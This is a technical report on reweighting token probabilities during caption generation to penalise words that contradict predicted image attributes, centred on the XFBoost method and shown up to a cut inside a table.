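# Penalising words that contradict an image's attributes while a caption is being generated

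## How a model writes a description, and how false attributes get in

Image captioning is the automatic writing of text about a picture. Most captioning systems today are vision-language models, neural networks that take an image and some text as input and produce more text. Their descriptions usually read well, but some of what they state is false. For example, a model may correctly recognise a jacket but describe its denim as leather. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning text about an image that the image contradicts or does not support. One remedy is attribute-based reweighting, which raises and lowers word probabilities during writing according to attributes that a separate image model has predicted. Which errors this can correct depends on how the captioning model produces words.

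The example used throughout is a shop's product photo of a plain cotton T-shirt. The captioning model has so far produced "A relaxed tee in soft", and the main candidates for the next word are "cotton" and "nylon".

### From photo to next word

An image encoder first turns the pixels into vectors of numbers, called image features, which the language part of the model takes in alongside the text. The product-description model that *XFBoost* (Peng and Sollami, 2022) builds on compresses the whole photo into one vector, which takes the place of a single token (the unit a language model writes, either a word or a piece of one). Many newer models use a separate vector for each patch of the image.

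Text then appears one token at a time. At every step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole description.

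Suppose the logits are 3.0 for "cotton", 2.5 for "nylon" and 1.0 for "polyester", with everything else negligible (the numbers are invented). Softmax gives probabilities of 57, 35 and 8 per cent. Lowering the logit of "nylon" by 1 changes them to 74, 16 and 10 per cent. The probabilities must add up to one, so whatever "nylon" loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "Cotton" gains most, but penalising one false word also makes other false words, such as "polyester", slightly more likely.

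Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "cotton". Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. With k = 2 and the original logits, it draws "nylon" 38 per cent of the time, so the description can name the wrong fabric even though the right word has the highest probability.

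Beam search keeps several partial sentences and returns the one with the highest overall score. It can still describe the cotton T-shirt as nylon. If "blend" follows "nylon" with probability 0.9, while the most likely word after "cotton" has a probability of only 0.5, then "nylon blend" scores higher, by about 0.32 to 0.29. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that captions generated with a beam of five generally mentioned fewer absent objects than those generated with a smaller beam. But in one model tuned by reinforcement learning, increasing the beam from one to five raised the share of captions with an absent object from 10.8 to 12.2 per cent.

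In all of these methods, each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next step. Once "nylon" is in the text, "water-resistant" is more likely to follow. Rohrbach and colleagues measured this effect for objects by comparing an ordinary captioning model with a copy that they had prevented from naming objects absent from the image. After the ordinary model named an absent object, the words that followed differed between the two models 47.3 per cent of the time.

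### Why the wrong word scores well

The usual explanation is the language prior, which is what the model would tend to write from text patterns alone. After "lightweight, quick-drying", "nylon" is a likely next word whatever the photo shows. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) describe a kitchen photo for which a model rates "fridge" highly although the picture contains a toaster. They also compared a model's next-token probabilities with and without the image. As the caption grew longer, the difference shrank and the model mentioned absent objects more often. Some of that shrinkage is harmless, since a caption that already mentions a kitchen contains part of the image's information. Still, it suggests that late words in a long description are less reliable than early ones.

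Rohrbach and colleagues studied the same question by training one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict words from the preceding words alone. Captioning models with many hallucinations tended to make the errors that the text-only model would make. In one such error, a caption put a fork next to a plate of broccoli. "Fork" was the text-only model's top prediction but was not among the image model's predictions.

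That evidence concerns objects, and attributes may work differently. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, found that the language prior barely predicted which false attributes a model would accept, while the signal computed from the image predicted them well. If they are right, some models misread attributes such as fabric from the image itself.

Sometimes a photo isn't enough to determine an attribute. In *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E-Commerce Text Listings from Images*, Singh (2025) used clothing data with fabric labels including "Cotton", "Polycotton", "Pure Cotton" and "Cotton Blend", and notes that people also have trouble telling these apart by eye.

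### Which errors count as attribute errors

Researchers commonly sort hallucinations by what they get wrong. An existence error names something that isn't there, such as a handbag beside the T-shirt. An attribute error gives a real object a false property. A relation error misstates how objects are related, such as by placing the shirt under a jacket that lies next to it. This report uses the same division as *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee and Song, 2025).

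Papers differ on which errors count as attribute errors. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, count a wrong number of objects as an object error, while *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) treats quantity, and even actions, as attributes. Two papers that both report "attribute hallucination" may therefore have counted different mistakes.

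For methods that penalise words, a more important distinction is whether a claim contradicts the image or merely lacks support in it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic. "Nylon" is intrinsic for the photo of the cotton shirt, while "designed by a Milanese tailor" is extrinsic. Both kinds appeared in the product descriptions that Peng and Sollami showed to human judges. One gave a dress cap sleeves that conflicted with the image, and another called a logo tank top a homage to "founder Thomas Burberry". Penalising contradictions leaves most invented details in place. A detector that predicts "cotton" gives a reason to penalise "nylon", because a garment's main fabric is usually one or the other, but it gives no reason to penalise "Burberry", because no predicted attribute competes with the name.

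*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent indication of how common false details are. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, described 346 images. A language model then answered 25,650 multiple-choice questions from the descriptions alone, with the option of declining. When it answered, it was right 93 to 94 per cent of the time for nearly every model's descriptions. Some of the remaining errors may come from the answering model rather than the descriptions. Attributes were among the three weakest of ten question categories, along with counts and camera features, but that ranking counts an unmentioned colour as a failure as well as a wrong one.

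### Where one can step in

Training a model to prefer descriptions that match the image is the most thorough option, but developers need its weights, the computing power to change them, and examples of better and worse text.

A simpler option is to put the detected attributes into the prompt. Singh did this for clothing listings, and the share of descriptions that contradicted the attributes fell from 12.7 to 7.1 per cent. This result makes the method look better than it is, because contradictions were measured against the system's own predicted attributes, and the predictor was weak (an average F1 score of 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect). If it predicts nylon for the cotton shirt, a listing that repeats "nylon" counts as consistent.

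A second pass can also correct the text afterwards by finding and rewriting false claims. This pass can check a complete sentence, but that sentence already contains whatever the model wrote because of the false word, so replacing "nylon" may leave "water-resistant" in place.

Decoding-time methods act between the softmax and the choice of token, before a false word can influence the words after it. They don't change the weights or, as Favero and colleagues point out for their own method, need access to them. They do need the token probabilities or logits at every step, and the ability to change them before the next token is drawn. This is possible for someone running an open model, but not through a service that returns only finished text.

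For the barred model in their experiment, Rohrbach and colleagues set the log probability of every absent object to a very low value during decoding, using human labels to identify which objects were absent. This was a blunt intervention, and even with perfect information it could remove a correct detail along with a false one. For one photo, the ordinary model wrote "A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee". The frisbee was real, but the animal wasn't a cat. With "cat" blocked, the output became "A black and white animal laying on the ground", which removed the error but also left out the frisbee.

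### What the measures capture

BLEU and ROUGE compare a generated text with one or more reference texts written by people, without using the image. BLEU counts how many of the generated text's short word sequences (usually up to four words) also occur in a reference, and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the generated text. Its common variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

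If the reference caption is "A relaxed tee in soft cotton jersey", the false caption "A relaxed tee in soft nylon jersey" scores well because it shares six of its seven words. The true caption "This cotton T-shirt has an easy fit" shares only one. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports a systematic version of this test, on captions into which researchers had inserted a single wrong word. BLEU-4 scored the original above the altered version 66.2 per cent of the time and ROUGE only 54.6 per cent, where chance would give about 50. Caption length also distorts the scores. One model's BLEU-4 fell from 41.2 to 9.8 when its captions grew from about 10 words to 43, because the references were short.

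Papers on decoding nevertheless often cite BLEU to show that an intervention did not harm text quality. This is a mistake, because BLEU measures overlap with a reference, not fluency. Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is, whether or not it is true, and the T-shirt sentence with one shared word is as fluent as the reference. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, found that every automatic metric they tried correlated below 0.1 with rated fluency, partly because nearly all their captions were fluent, which left little variation to track. BLEU and ROUGE scores were also lower for human-written captions than for those of four machine models, although raters clearly ranked the human captions highest for overall quality. A drop in BLEU after reweighting may therefore reflect broken grammar or only different wording.

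Perplexity is a more direct check on fluency, and it is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023) reports that average perplexity under the language model GPT-2 predicted human fluency ratings across systems.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, does use information about the image. It comes in two forms:

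$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

A caption that mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, when there is no bench, has a CHAIR$_i$ of one third. The original version of CHAIR covers 80 kinds of everyday object and their synonyms. T-shirts are not included, and even if they were, CHAIR would miss a false claim about their material. CHAIR also improves when the model mentions fewer doubtful things, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall as well, which is the share of objects present in the image that the caption names.

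The most direct automatic measure of attribute errors is the false-positive rate. An evaluator asks questions such as "Is the shirt nylon?" about shirts that aren't, and the rate is the share of these questions that the model answers with "yes". Zhang and colleagues use it as their main measure. It isolates attribute errors, but a model that always answered "no" would score zero, the best possible result. Answering a question about nylon is also a different task from writing a description when the prompt doesn't mention nylon. Free text is harder to score. *GLSim* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinated objects, concentrates on existence errors because there is no comprehensive benchmark that marks false attributes token by token.

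That leaves human ratings. Peng and Sollami asked participants three yes/no questions about each description: whether it was accurate, attractive and grammatically correct. This separates truth from fluency, which BLEU cannot do, but it doesn't measure what the description left out. Kasai and colleagues measure this by giving separate scores from 1 to 5 for precision (whether what the caption states is true) and recall (whether it covers what matters in the picture). Under their rules, "there is something on something" gets full marks for precision and the lowest mark for recall.

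Current systems show the same pattern. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o's descriptions let the reader answer only 36 per cent of the questions, but those answers were the most accurate, at 94.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions let the reader answer 74 per cent, with accuracy about one percentage point lower. A human rater looking at a small product photo may be no better able than the captioning model to tell cotton from a cotton blend.

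## XFBoost: raising and lowering word probabilities by predicted attributes

XFBoost, short for Extract-Finetune-Boost, writes product descriptions from a photo and a product title. Its decoding rule is one of the simplest forms of attribute-based reweighting. Peng and Sollami use "XB" for the version without fine-tuning, which predicts the attributes (extraction) and adjusts the word probabilities (boosting). Fine-tuning is a separate round of training, and the rule added little once they had done it.

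### Predicting the attributes

The attribute extractor is a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers. Peng and Sollami trained it on data from a public fashion competition, described in *The iMaterialist Fashion Attribute Dataset* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2019). The dataset has about a million product photos from the shopping site Wish, with 228 labels in eight groups: category, colour, gender, material, neckline, pattern, sleeve and style. The extractor outputs exactly one value for each attribute class. For the cotton T-shirt, it might output "cotton" for material, "white" for colour and "short-sleeved" for sleeve.

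One value per class suits some attributes better than others. In Guo and colleagues' data, an image has at most one neckline and one sleeve type, but it can have several colours, materials or patterns. Training images with at least one colour label have 1.9 on average, and those with a material label have 1.2. So if the T-shirt has navy stripes on white and the extractor outputs "white", the rule will wrongly treat "navy" as false and lower its probability.

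The extractor can also be wrong. Peng and Sollami don't report its accuracy, but the baseline results of Guo and colleagues give some idea of how hard the task was at the time. Their model's top guess recovered 86 per cent of sleeve labels, 52 per cent of material labels, 48 per cent of colour labels and 43 per cent of pattern labels. Part of the shortfall for colour is unavoidable, because one guess can't recover both labels when an item has two.

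Image models have improved since then, though fabric is still difficult. *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general models from 2025 on 18 clothing attributes, without training them for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged an F1 score of 0.64 and GPT-5 averaged 0.61. In *The MODA General Attribute Suite* (Mitra, 2026), a specialised model did somewhat better on fabric in studio product photos, with an F1 of 0.67, but its F1 for material was only 0.41 on cropped pictures of single garments.

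Mitra also tested what happens when a model has to give an answer for every attribute, as XFBoost's extractor does. The specialised model normally decides first whether an attribute applies to the garment. With that decision switched off, its overall F1 on the cropped pictures fell from 0.63 to 0.27. Missing labels exaggerate both this drop and the low material score, because two thirds of the possible labels are absent from the test data and the scoring counts any prediction there as false. Forced answers are still a problem for a penalty, because an extractor that must choose a neckline when the photo doesn't show one can lower the probability of "V-neck" without evidence.

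### Checking the prediction against the catalogue

Shops often have some attributes on record, and XFBoost can use these to filter the predictions. For each class, it keeps the extractor's prediction if the catalogue has the same value or no value, and deletes the prediction if the values differ. If the extractor predicts "cotton" for the T-shirt but the catalogue lists polyester, no material constraint remains, and the language model's original probabilities for cotton, polyester and nylon stay unchanged.

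The system discards a prediction that disagrees with the catalogue, which is cautious but a little odd, since Peng and Sollami call the catalogue values "ground truth". Because it doesn't substitute the catalogue's value, the check never adds information about a product. Where the catalogue has no entry, the extractor's output goes through unchecked, so the filter best protects the products that least needed an image model.

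The comparison also depends on the extractor and the catalogue dividing an attribute into the same values. Peng and Sollami map both sets of values onto a shared vocabulary, which has more than 50 materials, whereas the competition data has 34. Mitra gives an example of how badly such a mapping can fail. A model trained on one clothing dataset was tested on another whose labels included only two necklines, round and V-neck. It predicted "square" for 1,242 of 1,856 images, and its neckline F1 was 0.05. A different model, which matched images to the test dataset's own labels, scored 0.81. In XFBoost, the catalogue check would delete "square" wherever the catalogue listed "round". Without a catalogue entry, XFBoost would keep "square" and penalise "round" on a round-necked shirt.

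### The language model and its training text

The text comes from MAnTiS, an existing description model introduced by Jain and Sollami in *Multimodal Conditionality for Natural Language Generation* (2021). They built it from the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (2019). A ResNet-152 converts the photo into a single token. MAnTiS takes this token, followed by the product title, and generates the description.

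Some of the attribute words in its output probably come from the title and not the photo. One product in the test data had the title "Azur Tassel Hem Cotton Blouse", which names the fabric. Jain and Sollami suspected that titles might outweigh images, so in one version they randomly withheld the title during training. This made almost no difference to the scores. An informative title also creates a new way for XFBoost to fail. If the extractor predicts linen for this blouse and the catalogue has no material entry, the rule will lower the probability of "cotton", even though that word is in the product's title.

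MAnTiS and XFBoost both use FACAD, a dataset of fashion descriptions that Yang, Zhang and colleagues collected from the web for *Fashion Captioning* (2020). It has 993,000 images and 130,000 descriptions, which average 21 words. The descriptions are meant to sell clothes and are full of phrases like "retro flair". They also include details that no photo could show. One reference text describes a parka made of "pure-cotton Italian denim", but a photo can't show that the cotton is pure or that the denim is Italian.

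MAnTiS was already reasonably accurate. Jain and Sollami had two judges rate 200 descriptions, and 81 per cent of the ratings were positive for consistency with the title and image, and 82 per cent for grammar. In one error, the model wrote "white" for a denim-blue garment with faded patches. A colour prediction could help there, as long as the same patches didn't mislead the extractor.

### The rule

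At each step MAnTiS gives a probability to every token, and XFBoost adjusts the top-k candidates. If $t$ is the text so far and $w$ is a candidate, the adjusted value is

$$p'(w \mid t) = \delta(w)\, p(w \mid t)$$

The multiplier $\delta$ has three possible values:

$$\delta(w) = \begin{cases} 1+\mu & \text{if } \sum_j \sigma(w, a_j) > 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } \sum_j \sigma(w, a_j) = 0 \\ 1-\mu & \text{if } \sum_j \sigma(w, a_j) < 0 \end{cases}$$

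Here $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the attributes that remain after the catalogue check, and $\mu$ is the penalty strength, which has to lie between 0 and 1. The function $\sigma$ compares the candidate with one predicted attribute at a time. If $A_j$ is the attribute class that $a_j$ belongs to, then

$$\sigma(w, a_j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \text{ is similar to } a_j \\ -1 & \text{if } w \text{ is similar to another value in } A_j \\ 0 & \text{if } w \text{ matches nothing in } A_j \end{cases}$$

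"Similar" means that a measure of similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold, and a poor choice of either can make the rule penalise the wrong words. Peng and Sollami report no value for $\mu$, $k$ or the similarity threshold, so readers cannot reproduce the system exactly from the paper or tell how strong the tested penalty was.

As in ordinary top-k sampling, the adjusted values then have to be rescaled to add up to one.

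To see the rule at work, go back one word in the T-shirt description, to "A relaxed tee in". Suppose the extractor has predicted "cotton", $\mu$ is 0.5, and there are five candidates with the following (invented) probabilities:

| Candidate | Before | Agreement score | Multiplier | Product | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cotton | 0.30 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.450 | 0.47 |
| nylon | 0.25 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
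| soft | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.21 |
| silk | 0.15 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| a | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.11 |

With sampling, the chance of naming a wrong fabric at this step falls from 40 to 21 per cent. That's a large improvement, but about one description in five would still name a wrong fabric here. If the model draws "soft", "nylon" is again a candidate at the next step, and the rule has to be applied again.

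The words "soft" and "a" become slightly more probable although their multiplier is 1. This happens because the products sum to less than one. In general the sum is

$$1 + \mu\,(S - C)$$

where $S$ is the total original probability of the supported candidates and $C$ that of the conflicting ones. Whenever $C$ is larger than $S$, words that have nothing to do with the attributes gain.

The effect is stronger when the right word isn't among the candidates. Suppose they are "nylon" at 0.45, "silk" at 0.25, "soft" at 0.20 and "a" at 0.10. The rule has no word to raise, so it only halves the two fabrics, and the renormalised probabilities are 0.35, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.15. "Nylon" is still the most likely word, and the probability the two fabrics lost has gone to words that don't name a fabric. So a penalty can make a description vaguer instead of more accurate. If all the candidates conflict with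 the prediction, renormalising cancels the multipliers and the rule has no effect.

### How strong the penalty has to be

Under greedy decoding, what matters is whether the rule changes the ranking of the candidates. A conflicting word with original probability $p_c$ still beats a supported word with probability $p_s$ if

$$\frac{p_c}{p_s} > \frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ the right-hand side is 3, so the rule corrects a wrong word only if MAnTiS gave it less than three times the probability of the right word. If MAnTiS had given "nylon" 0.50 and "cotton" 0.15, the adjusted values would be 0.25 and 0.225, and the description would still contain "nylon".

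A larger $\mu$ moves this limit quickly. The right-hand columns below use the five candidates from the worked example.

| $\mu$ | A conflicting word wins if it was more than | Chance of "cotton" | Chance of "nylon" or "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time as probable | 30% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 times as probable | 37% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 3 times as probable | 47% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 9 times as probable | 59% | 9% |
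| 1 | never | 67% | 0% |

At $\mu = 1$ the penalty becomes a ban, since the probability of every conflicting candidate is multiplied by zero. The reward is much more limited, because it can at most double a supported word's probability before renormalising. A ban is a bad idea when the extractor is unreliable, because a single wrong prediction would make the true word impossible to generate. Even with human labels, Rohrbach and colleagues' blocking experiment lost some correct details.

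Even a moderate penalty can turn a correct description into a false one. If the extractor in the worked example predicts "nylon" for the cotton shirt, "cotton" and "silk" become the conflicting words. After the adjustment, "nylon" has a probability of 0.42 and "cotton" only 0.17, so greedy decoding writes "nylon" instead of the "cotton" it would have written without the rule.

Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how often the extractor is right in the cases where the rule changes the outcome. An extractor with high overall accuracy could still do harm if it was right mainly on the easy photos where MAnTiS had already chosen the right word, and a fairly inaccurate one could do some good if its mistakes were different from those of MAnTiS. But both models use closely related image networks, so they may well make the same mistake about a fabric with a misleading sheen. In that case the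 rule makes the false word more likely.

### What Bayes' rule would do instead

In the notation of Peng and Sollami, the adjusted value is the probability of a word given the text so far and the attributes. There is a standard formula for that quantity. For one attribute $a$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid t, a) \propto p(a \mid t, w)\; p(w \mid t)$$

So the right multiplier for each candidate is the probability that the attribute holds, given the text so far with that candidate added. Yang and Klein (2021) used this formula directly in *FUDGE*. They trained a small classifier to estimate $p(a \mid t, w)$, multiplied its output by the language model's probability for each of the 200 most likely tokens, and renormalised. XFBoost has the same structure but uses $\delta$ in place of the classifier's estimate.

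That substitution loses information, because $\delta$ doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence. With $\mu = 0.5$, the multiplier for a supported word is three times that for a conflicting one. Under Bayes' rule, this would mean that a text continuing with "cotton" is three times as likely to belong to a cotton product as one continuing with "nylon". The true ratio is probably far higher for these two words, but probably close to one for "white" and "cream", since two people could easily disagree about which of them a shirt is. XFBoost applies the same factor of three to both pairs, as long as its vocabulary treats the words as different values, and does so whether the extractor was 51 or 99 per cent confident.

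A graded multiplier is practical. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), which Peng and Sollami cite, computes one for every token in the vocabulary. It uses a smaller language model to predict the next token twice, once for text with a wanted property, such as a positive tone, and once for text without it. Comparing the two predictions gives the probability that the text has the property if it continues with each token. This raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. *GeDi* then raises the probability to a power greater than one to strengthen its effect. This no longer strictly follows Bayes' rule, which is why Yang and Klein decided against a similar adjustment. Like this power, the $\mu$ in XFBoost is a setting that someone has to choose, because no probability determines it.

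Bayes' rule also uses the text so far, while XFBoost evaluates each candidate word on its own. This matters for words that aren't errors themselves but make one more likely. "Water-resistant" isn't a material, so it gets a multiplier of 1, although it makes "nylon" a more likely next word. Yang and Klein's classifier estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute, so it can influence word choice earlier. When they asked for text about space, their system wrote "mysterious ship", even though "ship" wasn't on its list of space words, because the phrase led easily to a word that was. A similar classifier for fabrics could lower the probability of "water-resistant" before "nylon" came up.

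A more basic problem with treating XFBoost as conditioning on the attributes is that the extractor computes them from the same photo that MAnTiS already has. If a language model made full use of the photo, the extractor's output would add no information, and Bayes' rule would leave the model's probabilities unchanged. XFBoost can help only because MAnTiS doesn't make full use of the photo, which it receives as a single vector. I think XFBoost is best seen as a correction for a weak captioning model, and I would expect it to help less with a model that makes better use of the photo.

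Following Bayes' rule more closely doesn't prevent the loss of fluency either. Yang and Klein tested their method on completing rhymed couplets, where the second line had to fit a metre, rhyme and end a sentence. The unguided model never managed this, while the guided one succeeded 44 per cent of the time. But guidance lowered an automatic grammar score from 0.52 to 0.44 and raised average perplexity from 44 to 71. Metre and rhyme restrict a text far more than a fabric label does, so product descriptions should lose less fluency.

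### Conflicts that cancel, and inventions that match nothing

When there are several predicted attributes, XFBoost adds up a word's agreement scores and uses only the sign of the total. Most words belong to at most one attribute class, but some belong to two, and their scores can cancel. Suppose a shop's vocabulary lists "denim" both as a fabric and as a shade of blue, and the extractor predicts "cotton" for material and "denim" for colour. The token "denim" scores −1 for material and +1 for colour, so the total is zero and the multiplier is 1. XFBoost therefore doesn't penalise "denim" in "a shirt in soft denim", although the fabric is wrong.

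Using only the sign also means that a word that conflicts with two predictions gets the same penalty as a word that conflicts with one. Under Bayes' rule, if the attributes are independent given the text, each attribute would contribute its own factor, so strong evidence about the fabric could outweigh weak evidence about the colour.

A larger gap is that the rule does not penalise words that match no attribute. In the tank-top description that mentions "founder Thomas Burberry", each word of that phrase scores zero against every prediction and keeps a multiplier of 1. The same description mentions "lightweight cotton jersey", so if the extractor had predicted cotton, the rule would have raised the probability of "cotton" without penalising the invented founder. It could also make the name slightly more likely at any step where the conflicting candidates outweighed the supported ones.

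Some contradictions can go unpenalised in the same way, such as the false cap sleeves in the dress description. The competition data has only five sleeve values (long, short, puff, sleeveless and strapless). The rule therefore won't lower the probability of "cap sleeves" unless the shared vocabulary adds the term or the similarity measure happens to link it to another value.

### What the experiments found

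For their main test, Peng and Sollami randomly chose 150 products from FACAD and generated descriptions with MAnTiS alone and with MAnTiS plus XB. People saw each product's title and photo and answered the three yes/no questions about each description. XB significantly improved accuracy (p < 0.05), while attractiveness and grammar were comparable.

This is decent evidence that the descriptions became more accurate, but weaker evidence that fluency didn't suffer, because 150 products are too few to detect a modest loss. If each description had one independent grammar rating and about 82 per cent passed, as in the earlier study of MAnTiS, the margin of error on the difference between the two systems would be about nine percentage points either way. A drop from 82 to 76 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

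The test also can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward, because XB always applies both, with the same $\mu$. In the worked example, raising "cotton" alone would reduce the chance of a wrong fabric from 40 to 35 per cent, while lowering "nylon" and "silk" alone would reduce it to 25. But these figures depend on the invented probabilities, and real descriptions might behave differently.

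The abstract also describes XFBoost's output as "significantly more descriptive", but the three questions don't measure descriptiveness. A description could count as accurate whether it replaced a false fabric with the right one or only removed it.

The automatic scores point to some cost:

| Measure | MAnTiS | MAnTiS with XB | Relative change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.257 | 0.223 | −13% | yes |
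| BLEU-3 | 0.228 | 0.191 | −16% | yes |
| BLEU-4 | 0.201 | 0.164 | −18% | yes |
| ROUGE-L | 0.283 | 0.277 | −2% | no |
| METEOR | 0.198 | 0.172 | −13% | no |

METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, also gives credit for synonyms. In Peng and Sollami's table, all three BLEU scores fell significantly. This contradicts their conclusion that accuracy improved "at no expense of other dimensions", which explicitly include similarity to the reference descriptions.

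The paper's explanation for the lower scores is more convincing than its conclusion. MAnTiS was trained to imitate the reference texts, so any rule that changes its output will tend to reduce the overlap with them. BLEU-4 fell most and ROUGE-L least, which also fits a rule that changes single words here and there. Replacing one word in the middle of a sentence can break four of its four-word sequences but only two of its two-word sequences, and it shortens the longest subsequence shared with the reference by at most one word.

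It's harder to know whether the changed words were improvements, because BLEU falls whether the lost reference words were true or false. Some may have been false, or sales language that the photo didn't support, but others may have been correct. For example, if the extractor outputs "denim" as the only material for the parka in "pure-cotton Italian denim", the rule treats "cotton" as a competing value and lowers its probability, even though the word is correct and appears in the reference.

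The size of the scores is puzzling too. Jain and Sollami reported a BLEU-4 of 4.8 for MAnTiS on FACAD, or 0.048 on the scale used here, which is less than a quarter of the 0.201 in the later paper. They used an early release of the dataset with about 46,000 descriptions after cleaning, and the two papers may also have calculated BLEU differently. The comparison between MAnTiS with and without XB still holds, but comparing either score with results from other papers makes no sense.

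### Fine-tuning instead of reweighting

XFBoost addresses invented founders outside its decoding rule, with a reward model that predicts from the photo, title and description whether people would accept the description. Peng and Sollami first trained the model to tell a product's real description from that of another product in the same category, and then trained it on the human judgements from the first experiment. Those judgements covered overly specific claims as well as contradictions. The reward model agreed with the human label on 79.2 per cent of generated descriptions, and on 83.0 per cent when it also received the attributes.

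The system can use this model to reject a finished description and generate another. It can also use it to retrain MAnTiS, with the loss

$$L\,\bigl(1 + \rho\,(1 - C)\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $C$ is 1 for an accepted description and 0 for a rejected one, and $\rho$ is at least 1. A rejected description therefore counts at least twice as much in training as an accepted one. The extractor's mistakes can get in here as well, because a description could receive a bad label for contradicting the extracted attributes, even if it matched the photo.

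Fine-tuning significantly improved rated accuracy over the original MAnTiS, while grammar and attractiveness ratings stayed steady. Adding XB to the fine-tuned model raised accuracy slightly more, but not by a statistically significant amount. Peng and Sollami take this to mean that the language model had learned what XB used to enforce, so a shop could leave XB out and save computation. They may be right, but the fine-tuned model probably also made fewer errors of every kind, which left less for XB to correct, and a test of this size could easily miss a small remaining benefit.

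## Deciding when a word contradicts an attribute

An attribute penalty can lower the probability of "nylon" for a cotton shirt only if the system can identify "nylon" as a competitor of "cotton" and "soft" as compatible with it. Peng and Sollami use a similarity threshold to decide this, but don't name the similarity measure. They also don't specify which score applies when a word is similar enough to both the predicted value, which scores +1, and a rival value, which scores −1. Such overlap can easily occur with the usual measure of word similarity. If the +1 takes precedence, the rule rewards "nylon" on a cotton shirt, and if both scores count, they cancel and "nylon" goes unpenalised.

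### Why competing words have similar vectors

Language models represent words as vectors of numbers, and the usual way to compare two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. This works well for synonyms, but opposites also appear in similar contexts, as in "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" (*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026). In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly" but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive" (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*,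 2016). The neighbours of "small" include "tiny" and "large", according to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019).

Cotton and nylon are co-hyponyms (members of the same category) rather than opposites, but co-hyponyms also tend to have similar vectors. In *Using Distributional Thesaurus Embedding for Co-hyponymy Detection* (2020), "owl" is closer to "crow" and "vulture" than to "animal". If the same is true of fabrics, "cotton" is closer to the contradictory word "nylon" than to the compatible word "fabric".

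Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, measured how well cosine similarity separates synonyms from antonyms, using 2,100 English word pairs split evenly between the two. With standard word vectors, a random synonym pair had a higher cosine than a random antonym pair only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

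Newer models have the same problem. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, found that synonym and antonym pairs had much the same distribution of cosines in older and newer embedding models. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, examined the internal layers of three language models, including a small GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, and called cosine "a poor diagnostic". In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama, the cosine was close to 1 whatever the relation between the words.

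The models do contain the missing information, though. Diera and Scherp also trained a linear classifier on the models' internal vectors for short sentences containing both words of a pair. At its best layer, it recognised 98 per cent of antonym pairs in Llama and 73 per cent in GPT-2. It recognised fewer synonym pairs, 74 per cent in Llama and 54 per cent in GPT-2. The lower synonym scores are a problem for matching, because the system has to recognise other names for the right fabric as well as the names of wrong ones.

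### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the extractor has predicted "cotton" for the T-shirt, and the material class contains only "cotton" and "nylon". The cosines in this table are invented. "Pima" is a variety of cotton, and "polyamide" is a common name for nylon on clothing labels.

| Candidate | Cosine with "cotton" | Cosine with "nylon" | Matches above 0.5 | Matches above 0.8 | Nearest entry, if above 0.5 |
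|---|---|---|---|---|---|
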